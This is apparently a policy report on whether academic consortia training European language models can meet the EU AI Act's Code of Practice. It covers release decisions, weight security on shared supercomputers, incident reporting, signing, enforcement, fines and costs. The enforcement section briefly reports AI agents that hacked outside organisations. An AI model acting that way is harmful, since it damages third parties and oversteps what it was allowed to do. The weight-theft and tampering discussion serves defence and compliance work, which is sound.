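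**Deciding whether to go ahead.** Signatories define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, add a safety margin, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, they must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

This decision could cause trouble for EUROPA, because publishing the weights was a condition of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. If Domyn, the likely provider, followed the Code and found the risk unacceptable, it could not publish them. Since the challenge's rules also require compliance with the AI Act, Domyn would have a good argument that the duty to reduce systemic risk comes first. It would be better to settle this with the Commission before the model is finished and has a launch date.

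**Adding safeguards.** The data team can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and the trainers can teach the model to refuse certain requests. A company that runs the model can monitor what users type and what the model answers. The Code requires safeguards to suit how the signatory distributes the model, and most of these methods are weaker when the weights are public, because users can switch off a filter that runs outside the model and may be able to undo the model's refusals. Filtering the data should last longer, although a user could train the missing knowledge back in. The consortium could also offer access through an online interface for a while before it publishes the weights.

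### Reports, responsibilities and records

By the day of release, the signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable, describes the tests and their results, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version without delay. The trainers can write most of the report, but the part on security also needs information from the hosting centre, because the signatory must justify any departure from the Code's listed measures.

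The signatory must also name senior people to oversee, manage, monitor and check its handling of systemic risk, and give them enough staff, money and computing time. Under the Code's template arrangement, the person who monitors risk must not also run the activities that create it. At a university, that would seem to rule out a vice-rector for research as the monitor. A consortium's steering board cannot easily take on these roles, since the Code defines a management body as a corporate organ appointed under national law. The provider must fill them from its own organisation, even if most of the engineers work elsewhere.

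Serious incidents have short deadlines, which start when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

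The signatory updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep its incident records for at least five years, and its documentation of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. Partners that follow only the usual grant rules could delete their files after about five years, when the provider might still need them.

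### Protecting the weights on a shared machine

The provider must protect the model's weights on a supercomputer that it does not run and that hundreds of other projects use. This duty starts with the large pre-training run, because the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from that point.

Signatories must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers they intend to keep out. These include insiders and outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. The next table compares some of the Code's measures with EuroHPC JU's hosting template, which contains only minimum requirements, so individual centres may do more.

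| Measure in the Code | Hosting template | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted physical access | Reception, badges, security zones, video surveillance | Small |
| Intrusion detection and a team to respond | Intrusion detection, activity monitoring, on-call IT staff | Small |
| Multi-factor login | User authentication, with no method specified | Depends on the centre |
| Regular software updates | Vulnerability scanning, with no deadline for fixes | Depends on the centre |
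| Register of all stored copies of the weights | None | The team must keep one |
| Encrypted storage, with decryption only in temporary memory | Not required for users' models | The team and the centre must arrange it |
| Background checks on people who could read the weights | Not required for this purpose | Includes the centre's administrators and staff from every partner |

The centres are strongest on physical security and weakest on measures specific to AI models. A centre generally has no reason to track one project's weights, which look like any other large files. The template requires it to separate the EuroHPC machine from its national systems, but not to separate EuroHPC projects from each other.

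Shared use also weakens the Code's assumption that outside attackers start with no access to the target organisation. On a EuroHPC machine, someone with a stolen login can already use the same system as the model. That account normally cannot open another project's files, but an attacker may be able to read them by using a software flaw to gain "root" access, which is an administrator's control of the computer.

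Copying the weights need not take long. A model with a trillion parameters occupies about two terabytes if each parameter takes two bytes. The template requires an outside connection of at least 100 gigabits per second, which could carry two terabytes in under three minutes at full speed. Real transfers would be slower, but they would not necessarily look suspicious, because supercomputers are built to handle very large files.

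### What happened in 2020

Attackers broke into several European supercomputing centres in May 2020. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported nearly a dozen affected supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reported that five clusters in Baden-Württemberg, Germany, were unavailable and that the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, which now runs JUPITER, had confirmed an incident.

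Davenport (2026), who led the response at the University of Bath, describes the attack in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*. The attackers moved between centres with researchers' SSH keys, which replace passwords for remote logins. The researcher keeps a private key, and the centre stores the matching public one. Many researchers have accounts at several centres, and some leave a private key on one supercomputer to log in to another. An intruder who controls the first machine can steal that key, and other files in the same folder may show which machines to try. The centre cannot find out how well its users protect their keys.

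Staff at another centre reported that their intruder had gained root access. At Bath, the team found some evidence of unauthorised access and of preparatory work by the attackers. About a week after the first warning, it still had no evidence of whether they had taken anything. Press reports said the attackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but Davenport suspects this may have been camouflage. People without access to classified information still do not know which flaw the attackers used.

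A provider whose model was on such a machine could not tell the AI Office whether anybody had copied it. The Code covers reasonable suspicion as well as established facts, so the provider should report a probable theft within five days of learning of it. But it may not learn of it quickly. Jülich's warning reached ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer service, through the German and then the British branch of the manufacturer Cray. Under the hosting template, centres must tell users without delay about incidents "impacting the use" of the machine. An intruder who copied files without interrupting anything might not trigger that duty, and any warning would go to account holders, who may not work for the provider.

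Centres were still dealing with the same weaknesses in 2026. After a critical flaw in Linux was disclosed, EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, found 193 private keys in users' folders that could have given access to its clusters. In July, CINECA, which operates Leonardo, closed the login nodes of all its clusters because of a vulnerability (*Temporary suspension of access to Leonardo, G100, Pitagora, EFGW login nodes*, 2026). Both centres were taking precautions, and neither reported stolen data in its notice.

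Fixing a security flaw can disrupt training. Davenport notes that emptying a supercomputer of running jobs before an update can take a week or more, and Bath updated its machine only once a year. CINECA's *Temporary suspension of access and production due to a security vulnerability* announced that the centre was killing all running jobs because of a critical flaw. TUHH's *HPC Partially/Fully Shut Down* (2026) describes a similar closure of all GPU nodes at Hamburg University of Technology. These decisions protect the weights, but the provider has no say in them, and the project may lose part of its allocation.

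### What a consortium could do about it

The Code lets signatories replace its listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives. It also lets them increase protection as the model becomes more capable, so a half-trained model does not need the same protection as a finished one.

A consortium could therefore pre-train on the shared machine under reasonable precautions, then move the weights to a smaller, more tightly controlled system for fine-tuning and testing. During pre-training, it could use separate accounts with two-factor login, forbid members from storing private keys on the machine, encrypt saved copies of the weights and delete old ones. It should also ask the centre in writing to warn a named person at the provider about any suspected break-in, even if the machine is running normally.

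The best protection would be a section of the machine reserved for the project, with few accounts and its own storage. A centre may hesitate to offer this because the template requires the same quality of service for all users, so the JU might have to agree. A reserved section would also take up computing time that other projects could have used. That seems justified for a model with dangerous capabilities, and a centre that will not reserve a section is probably the wrong place to finish the training.

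### The exemption for weaker models

Many consortia may not need the Code's security measures, because a model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The Code does not explain this exemption, but the reason is fairly clear. A thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than one they could download for free.

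A EuroHPC model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP would probably qualify, since companies have published the weights of very capable models. Each comparison is with a single version of one model, so the consortium cannot combine the best features of several open models to make its own look weaker.

The Code does not explain how to compare two models with different strengths. A European model might be worse than an open rival at programming and science but better at Maltese. A strict reading would deny the exemption, because the European model is not inferior in everything. However, signatories must interpret the Code in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risks. For theft, the most important abilities are those relevant to weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms. If the open rival is clearly stronger in all of these, better Maltese should not matter much, although it could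 matter for manipulation. A consortium should record the comparison and repeat it during training, because a weaker model may catch up.

The exemption covers only the Code's security commitment, so the other nine still apply. Article 55 also still requires an adequate level of cybersecurity. A signatory can reasonably argue that the Code shows what is adequate for a weaker model, but a provider that has not signed would have to make that case to the Commission itself.

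An intruder could also alter the training data or the weights, and the consortium would then publish the altered model under its own name. The exemption removes some security measures, including the Code's check for tampering with training data, though reviewing the data is still one of the suggested methods of risk analysis. Even an exempt consortium should keep verified copies of its data and weights.

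Security matters for a stronger model even if the consortium intends to publish the weights, because the decision to publish comes after the risk assessment. If the tests show that the model is too dangerous to release, withholding it helps only if nobody has already stolen the weights. A consortium that withholds the model would have to keep protecting the weights or delete them securely, including any copies in the centre's backups.

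### After the weights are public

The Code's security commitment ends when the weights become available for download. The other commitments continue, but the provider has much less control over the model.

If a serious problem appears, a signatory may have to withdraw or recall the model. A company that offers its model only through its own website can switch it off. A consortium that has released its model for download can remove the download page and publish a corrected version, but copies already downloaded will keep working. The assessment before release should therefore also consider how the model might be used in later years, with better tools and further training.

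Signatories must monitor a model after release, and the Code's suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and watching public forums, software repositories and known malware. A consortium can do all of this, though it cannot see what people type into copies that run on their own machines. Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, which is easier with open weights because a public download can count as access. The evaluators also need access to any version with fewer safeguards, which the consortium may prefer not to publish.

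Someone other than the provider will usually notice an incident first. Suppose a small software firm adapts the model for a water company, and the resulting system shuts down the pumps, causing lasting damage. Both companies know at once but might not think to tell the consortium. If the provider learns of the incident from a newspaper two weeks later, its two-day deadline for reporting starts then. It must also investigate the cause, but the software firm has the inputs and outputs that would explain it. The provider can submit an incomplete report as long as it records what is missing.

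A provider that is a signatory must look for incidents in media and police reports, research papers and incident databases, and must tell users how to report problems. At a minimum, the download page should give an address for reports, and someone at the provider should read them every day, including at weekends. Partner companies can agree by contract to pass on incidents and share their logs. A licence could require everyone else who downloads the model to report incidents, but it might then no longer count as open-source, which could breach a funder's condition that the model be open.

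The provider must also revise its Model Report if new evidence undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. With an open model, that evidence may come from other people's work, such as a new tool that makes the model much better at finding software flaws. The people who trained the model may have left by then, so the provider needs to keep at least a few people who understand it well enough to judge the change.

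It is unclear when this work ends. Under the Code, monitoring continues until the signatory retires the model from the market. A consortium could argue that it retires an open model by removing its own download page. But the European Commission counts a model's use as part of its life, and people may keep using copies for years. A consortium that wants to stop monitoring should tell the AI Office its reasons beforehand and keep the reporting address open after removing the download page.

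## Whether an academic consortium could sign the Code of Practice

The European Commission's rules allow a university to sign the Code of Practice. A consortium without legal personality would struggle to find anyone entitled to sign for it. For a model below 10^25 FLOP, a university could comply with the Code using the people and records it already has. Above that threshold, it would need permanent staff and funding that continues after the research grant ends, which few academic model projects have.

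### Who may sign

A provider signs by emailing a completed form to the AI Office. Someone with "sufficient authority to bind the provider", such as a senior executive, must sign the form, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). At a university, this is normally the rector or another officer who can sign contracts for the whole institution, rather than the professor who runs the project.

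The European Commission also lets a "potential future provider" sign, so a consortium can choose its provider, and that provider can sign, long before there is a model to release. The Commission sets no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

The Commission's instructions do not mention universities, public bodies or groups without legal personality. A public university clearly qualifies. A consortium that exists only as a contract needs a person who can bind it, and under the usual DESCA terms the coordinator cannot do so.

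The members could authorise the coordinator to sign for all of them, or each member could sign. The AI Office would then have several legal persons sharing one commitment, with no rule about which of them must do what. It might accept this arrangement, but nobody seems to have tested it. It would be simpler for the organisation that will release the model to sign in its own name.

The Code's copyright chapter covers every general-purpose model that a signatory places on the EU market. If Charles University signed it because of OpenEuroLLM, the commitment would also cover any general-purpose model that another department placed on that market. Before signing, the university would need a list of all such models, which few universities are likely to keep. An association or company that the partners set up for the project would avoid this problem because it would release no other models.

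One partner's signature does not cover the others. Domyn, the likely provider of EUROPA's model, has signed the Code. If the Commission treated the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft as a joint provider, Fraunhofer would have to sign for itself or show that it complies in some other way.

### Signing chapter by chapter

A provider may sign one or two of the Code's three chapters, but it then gets the benefits of signing only for those. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

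Under Article 56(7) of the AI Act, providers of models without systemic risk may sign up only to the commitments that match their ordinary duties, or they may volunteer for the full Code. The Commission asks volunteers to specify which of their models they will manage under the Safety and Security chapter.

| Planned model | Relevant chapters | Value of signing |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source, below 10^25 FLOP | Copyright | Small, because the open-source exemption already removes most of the paperwork |
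| Research-only licence, below 10^25 FLOP | Transparency, copyright | Moderate, because the provider must keep full documentation |
| Any licence, above 10^25 FLOP | All three | Large, because the Commission would otherwise have to judge the provider's own methods |

A consortium that plans a series of models could use the voluntary route as practice. It would write a Safety and Security Framework for a small model, run the tests and find out which partner has which records, while a missing record would not yet break the law. This takes staff away from research, and the signatory publicly commits to work that the Act does not require for that model. It makes most sense for a project like OpenEuroLLM, which has released a 9-billion-parameter model and wants to train a much larger one.

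### Who has signed

Judging by the names, no university, research institute or public body is on the list of signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 organisations, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. They include the largest American developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and European companies such as Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Domyn.

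About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025), and the European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026. By September, eight small organisations had left the list and one had joined. The list does not include reasons for the departures, but some of the eight may have found that they were not providers of general-purpose models.

Domyn is on the list of signatories but may not have signed the Safety and Security chapter, because a provider without a systemic-risk model may sign only the other two. The Commission does not publish which companies did so. If Domyn signed only those two, it should also sign the Safety and Security chapter before EUROPA's model approaches the threshold.

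The public bodies behind Apertus and PLLuM have not signed, but the lack of academic signatories is only weak evidence that universities can't do the work the Code requires. None of the academic models described above has passed 10^25 FLOP, and the provider of an open-source model below that level gains little from signing. Academics also helped write the Code, in a drafting process that the European Commission says involved more than 1,400 people from industry, universities, civil society and other groups. Providers can also manage without signing. Meta, which has released some of the most widely used open models, has not signed.

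### What a signature changes

The Commission supervises signatories mainly by checking whether they do what the Code describes. A provider that hasn't signed has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's. It also warns that such a provider may receive more requests for information and for access to the model, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

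A consortium saves little effort by not signing. Its provider would still have to evaluate the model, protect the weights and report incidents, and would have to study the Code closely enough to compare its own measures with it. The provider would, however, be freer to choose its methods. A university might, for example, propose a testing programme that relies on academic reviewers who would not count as independent under the Code. It is uncertain whether the AI Office would accept this, and the university would have to justify the programme before release.

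Signing the Code does not prove compliance with the Act. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), only meeting harmonised standards, which the EU's standards bodies write, creates a legal presumption that a provider complies. A signatory that ignores its commitments is as exposed to enforcement as any other provider, and its failures are easier to spot because the Code is more specific than the Act. For example, the Code sets fixed deadlines for incident reports, while the Act sets none for model providers.

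Signatories can also join a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Members exchange views on how to apply the Code, may comment on draft guidance, and meet at least once a year, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The Taskforce may be more useful to a university group than to Google, because university groups mostly lack the lawyers and lobbyists that large companies can use to find out what the AI Office expects.

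Article 101 of the Act also requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The article gives no percentage, and no decided case shows how much the commitments affect the fine.

A new signatory can no longer count on a grace period. The European Commission promised that, for the first year, it would not treat signatories as having broken the Code if they had not yet implemented all of it, but said it would enforce full compliance, with fines, from 2 August 2026. Its FAQ on signing still has softer wording about good faith, but the Commission justifies this by the Code's recent publication, which will not apply to a university signing in 2027.

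The AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", meetings between its specialists and a provider about the provider's practices, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It uses its formal powers if those talks fail to resolve its concerns. A consortium that contacts the AI Office early would probably face questions well before any penalty.

### Enforcement since August 2026

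The Commission has so far mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On safety, the Commission asked developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It did not question every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. On copyright, it wrote to developers that had not published a summary of their training data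 or had not answered informal questions.

The copyright requests matter most to academic projects. Even a consortium with a modest model could draw the AI Office's attention, because a missing summary is easy to detect from outside. The reports mention only companies as recipients, and no university is publicly known to have received a request.

Attention then moved to the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October, Virkkunen disclosed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026),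 which cites Euronews. By late November, it had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission had announced no fine by early December.

The AI Office is small for this work. In 2026 it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office also has some outside help, including a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

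The German MEP Axel Voss complains in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) that enforcement is weaker than he would like. Three civil society groups argued in November that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check figures such as compute use.

The AI Office is small, so it is unlikely to look closely at a European model that trails the leaders while the same few dozen people are investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The consortium also can't expect much individual help, and it may wait a long time for an answer about, say, a joint signature. Checking compute claims would be easier for EuroHPC models than for most others, because the hosting centres keep job records that the JU can audit.

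An academic provider could also face a fine long after its project has ended. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft Commission rules that set a five-year limit on imposing fines. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five years, up to a maximum of ten. Model providers would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. If the draft becomes law, a university could have to hire a law firm in 2035 to defend a model it trained on a three-year grant.

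### How high a fine can go

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models. It can also fine one that ignores a formal request, gives false or incomplete answers, or refuses access to the model. The ceiling is

**maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover**

Three per cent of €500 million is €15 million, so every provider with a turnover below €500 million has the same ceiling.

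| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €60,000 | €15 million | 750% |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €800 million | €24 million | €24 million | 3% |

Article 101 is harsher on small providers than the rest of the Act. Under Article 99(6), the maximum fine for a small company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems is a percentage of its turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €60,000 for a breach in the 3% band. Article 101 has no equivalent rule, so the same company would risk up to €15 million, 250 times as much, as the provider of a general-purpose model.

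This summer's amendments do not seem to have changed this. Wilson Sonsini, writing after the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect, gives the same ceiling for model providers and no lower one for small firms.

The maximum is a poor guide to the likely fine, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. A first fine of €15 million on a university that had cooperated would be very hard to defend in court. The maximum equals about 40% of OpenEuroLLM's total budget.

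### What the work might cost

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what it costs to carry out the Safety and Security chapter. The closest official guidance is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the commitment on risk management. Neither the Code nor the study's summary gives figures for the staff, money and computing power that signatories must provide.

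As a rough estimate of the scale, suppose that one person costs €100,000 a year including overheads, and that a university needs the following staff for one model above 10^25 FLOP. The staffing figures are deliberately lean assumptions.

| Work | People in the release year | People in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk and preparing the release decision | 1 | 0.5 |
| Monitoring and checking by people outside the project | 1 | 0.5 |
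| Evaluating the model | 3 | 0.5 |
| Security | 1 | 0 |
| Documentation, incident reports and contact with the AI Office | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **2.5** |
| **Cost** | **€700,000** | **€250,000** |

The estimated staffing cost over the release year and the next five years is €1.95 million, excluding outside evaluators and computing time. A large project could afford this, since it is about 5% of OpenEuroLLM's €37.4 million budget. If the true staffing cost were twice the estimate, the share would still be only about 10%.

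The distribution of the money is a bigger obstacle than the total. The provider would spend about as much on these duties as the average OpenEuroLLM partner receives for all its work, so the partners would have to give it a larger share of the budget from the start. And €1.25 million of the cost comes after the release year, when the grant will probably have ended.

Testing also uses computing time. If a team set aside 2% of the 5.6 million GPU hours needed to reach 10^25 FLOP, it would have about 110,000 for tests, more than twice the minimum for the JU's largest industrial access mode. The time is free if the team asks for it in its application, but otherwise it may have to apply again.

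### Whether small providers get an easier route

Recital 109 of the Act calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply without excessive cost. Under Article 56(5), reporting commitments in codes of practice must reflect differences in providers' size and capacity. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, small and mid-sized companies may be exempt from some reporting.

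Universities are usually too large for this relief. The EU generally defines a small or medium-sized company as one with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A university with 8,000 employees exceeds the staff limit even if only six of them work on the model. A spin-off could qualify, as long as the university or another large organisation does not control it. The partners would then get the simplified route, but the spin-off would have hardly any assets to pay a fine.

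A university has a better argument under Article 56(5), which refers to "size and capacity" and does not mention companies. It can also cite the principle of proportionality, which the Commission's study uses to interpret the Code's rules on risk management. But the study also applies the principle of *effet utile*, which requires reading a rule so that it has practical effect. Proportionality might therefore let a university give one person a role that a large company would give to a department, but it would not let the university leave the role empty, because then nobody would be checking the risks.

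### Whether a university could keep it up

Academic projects have some advantages. OpenEuroLLM published almost everything about how it made Prelude, so much of the information the AI Office might request is already public. Language technology groups have experience building benchmarks. A consortium model that is clearly weaker than the best open models could be exempt from the Code's security commitment and perhaps from the requirement for outside evaluators.

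A group that can measure how well a model translates Latvian may not know how to test whether the model helps someone make a nerve agent. Specialists who can are scarce, and the largest AI companies compete for them. The AI Office has also put out a tender for technical help on AI safety, which includes European Commission plans to evaluate AI agents. The tender may eventually encourage more firms to offer evaluations, but at first it adds another buyer.

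Consortia could partly solve the problem of finding independent evaluators by testing each other's models. The Code excludes evaluators who depend on the signatory, financially or otherwise, but sharing a funder with the signatory is not the same as depending on it. A team from EuroLLM could plausibly evaluate an OpenEuroLLM model if the two projects had no partners in common and no contract that made one depend on the other. The evaluators would still need the right expertise, and two small research communities that review each other's grant applications may not be very critical of each other.

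The hosting centres and the JU could also give several projects shared use of a protected section of a supercomputer, a standard set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and an office that receives incident reports every day of the week. This would be much cheaper than building them in each consortium, and the staff would stay when a grant ended. The provider would remain responsible for the results, and a centre that belonged to the consortium could not act as its outside evaluator.

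The case for an academic provider is weakest on continuity. A doctoral student or postdoc typically has a contract for a few years and gains publications from training a model, not from reading incident reports about an old one. Some incident reports are due within two days. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the provider also has 14 days to answer companies that need information to build on the model, unless it has a good reason for delay. Each task is small, but someone who understands the model has to be there to do it, possibly for a decade.

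A university could therefore sign and carry out the full Code if it had a permanent unit for the work, such as a national AI institute or a supercomputing centre with its own language group. A project with only a three-year grant and no agreed successor could also sign, but it would have no staff to meet its commitments after the grant ended. Such a project should either keep its training compute below 10^25 FLOP or hand the release to a permanent organisation.

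The JU could help by asking for a funded plan for the years after release before it grants enough compute to cross the threshold. On the figures above, €1.25 million would pay for five years. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Consortia could use that review to ask for a form that several partners can sign together and for rules on shared evaluation services.
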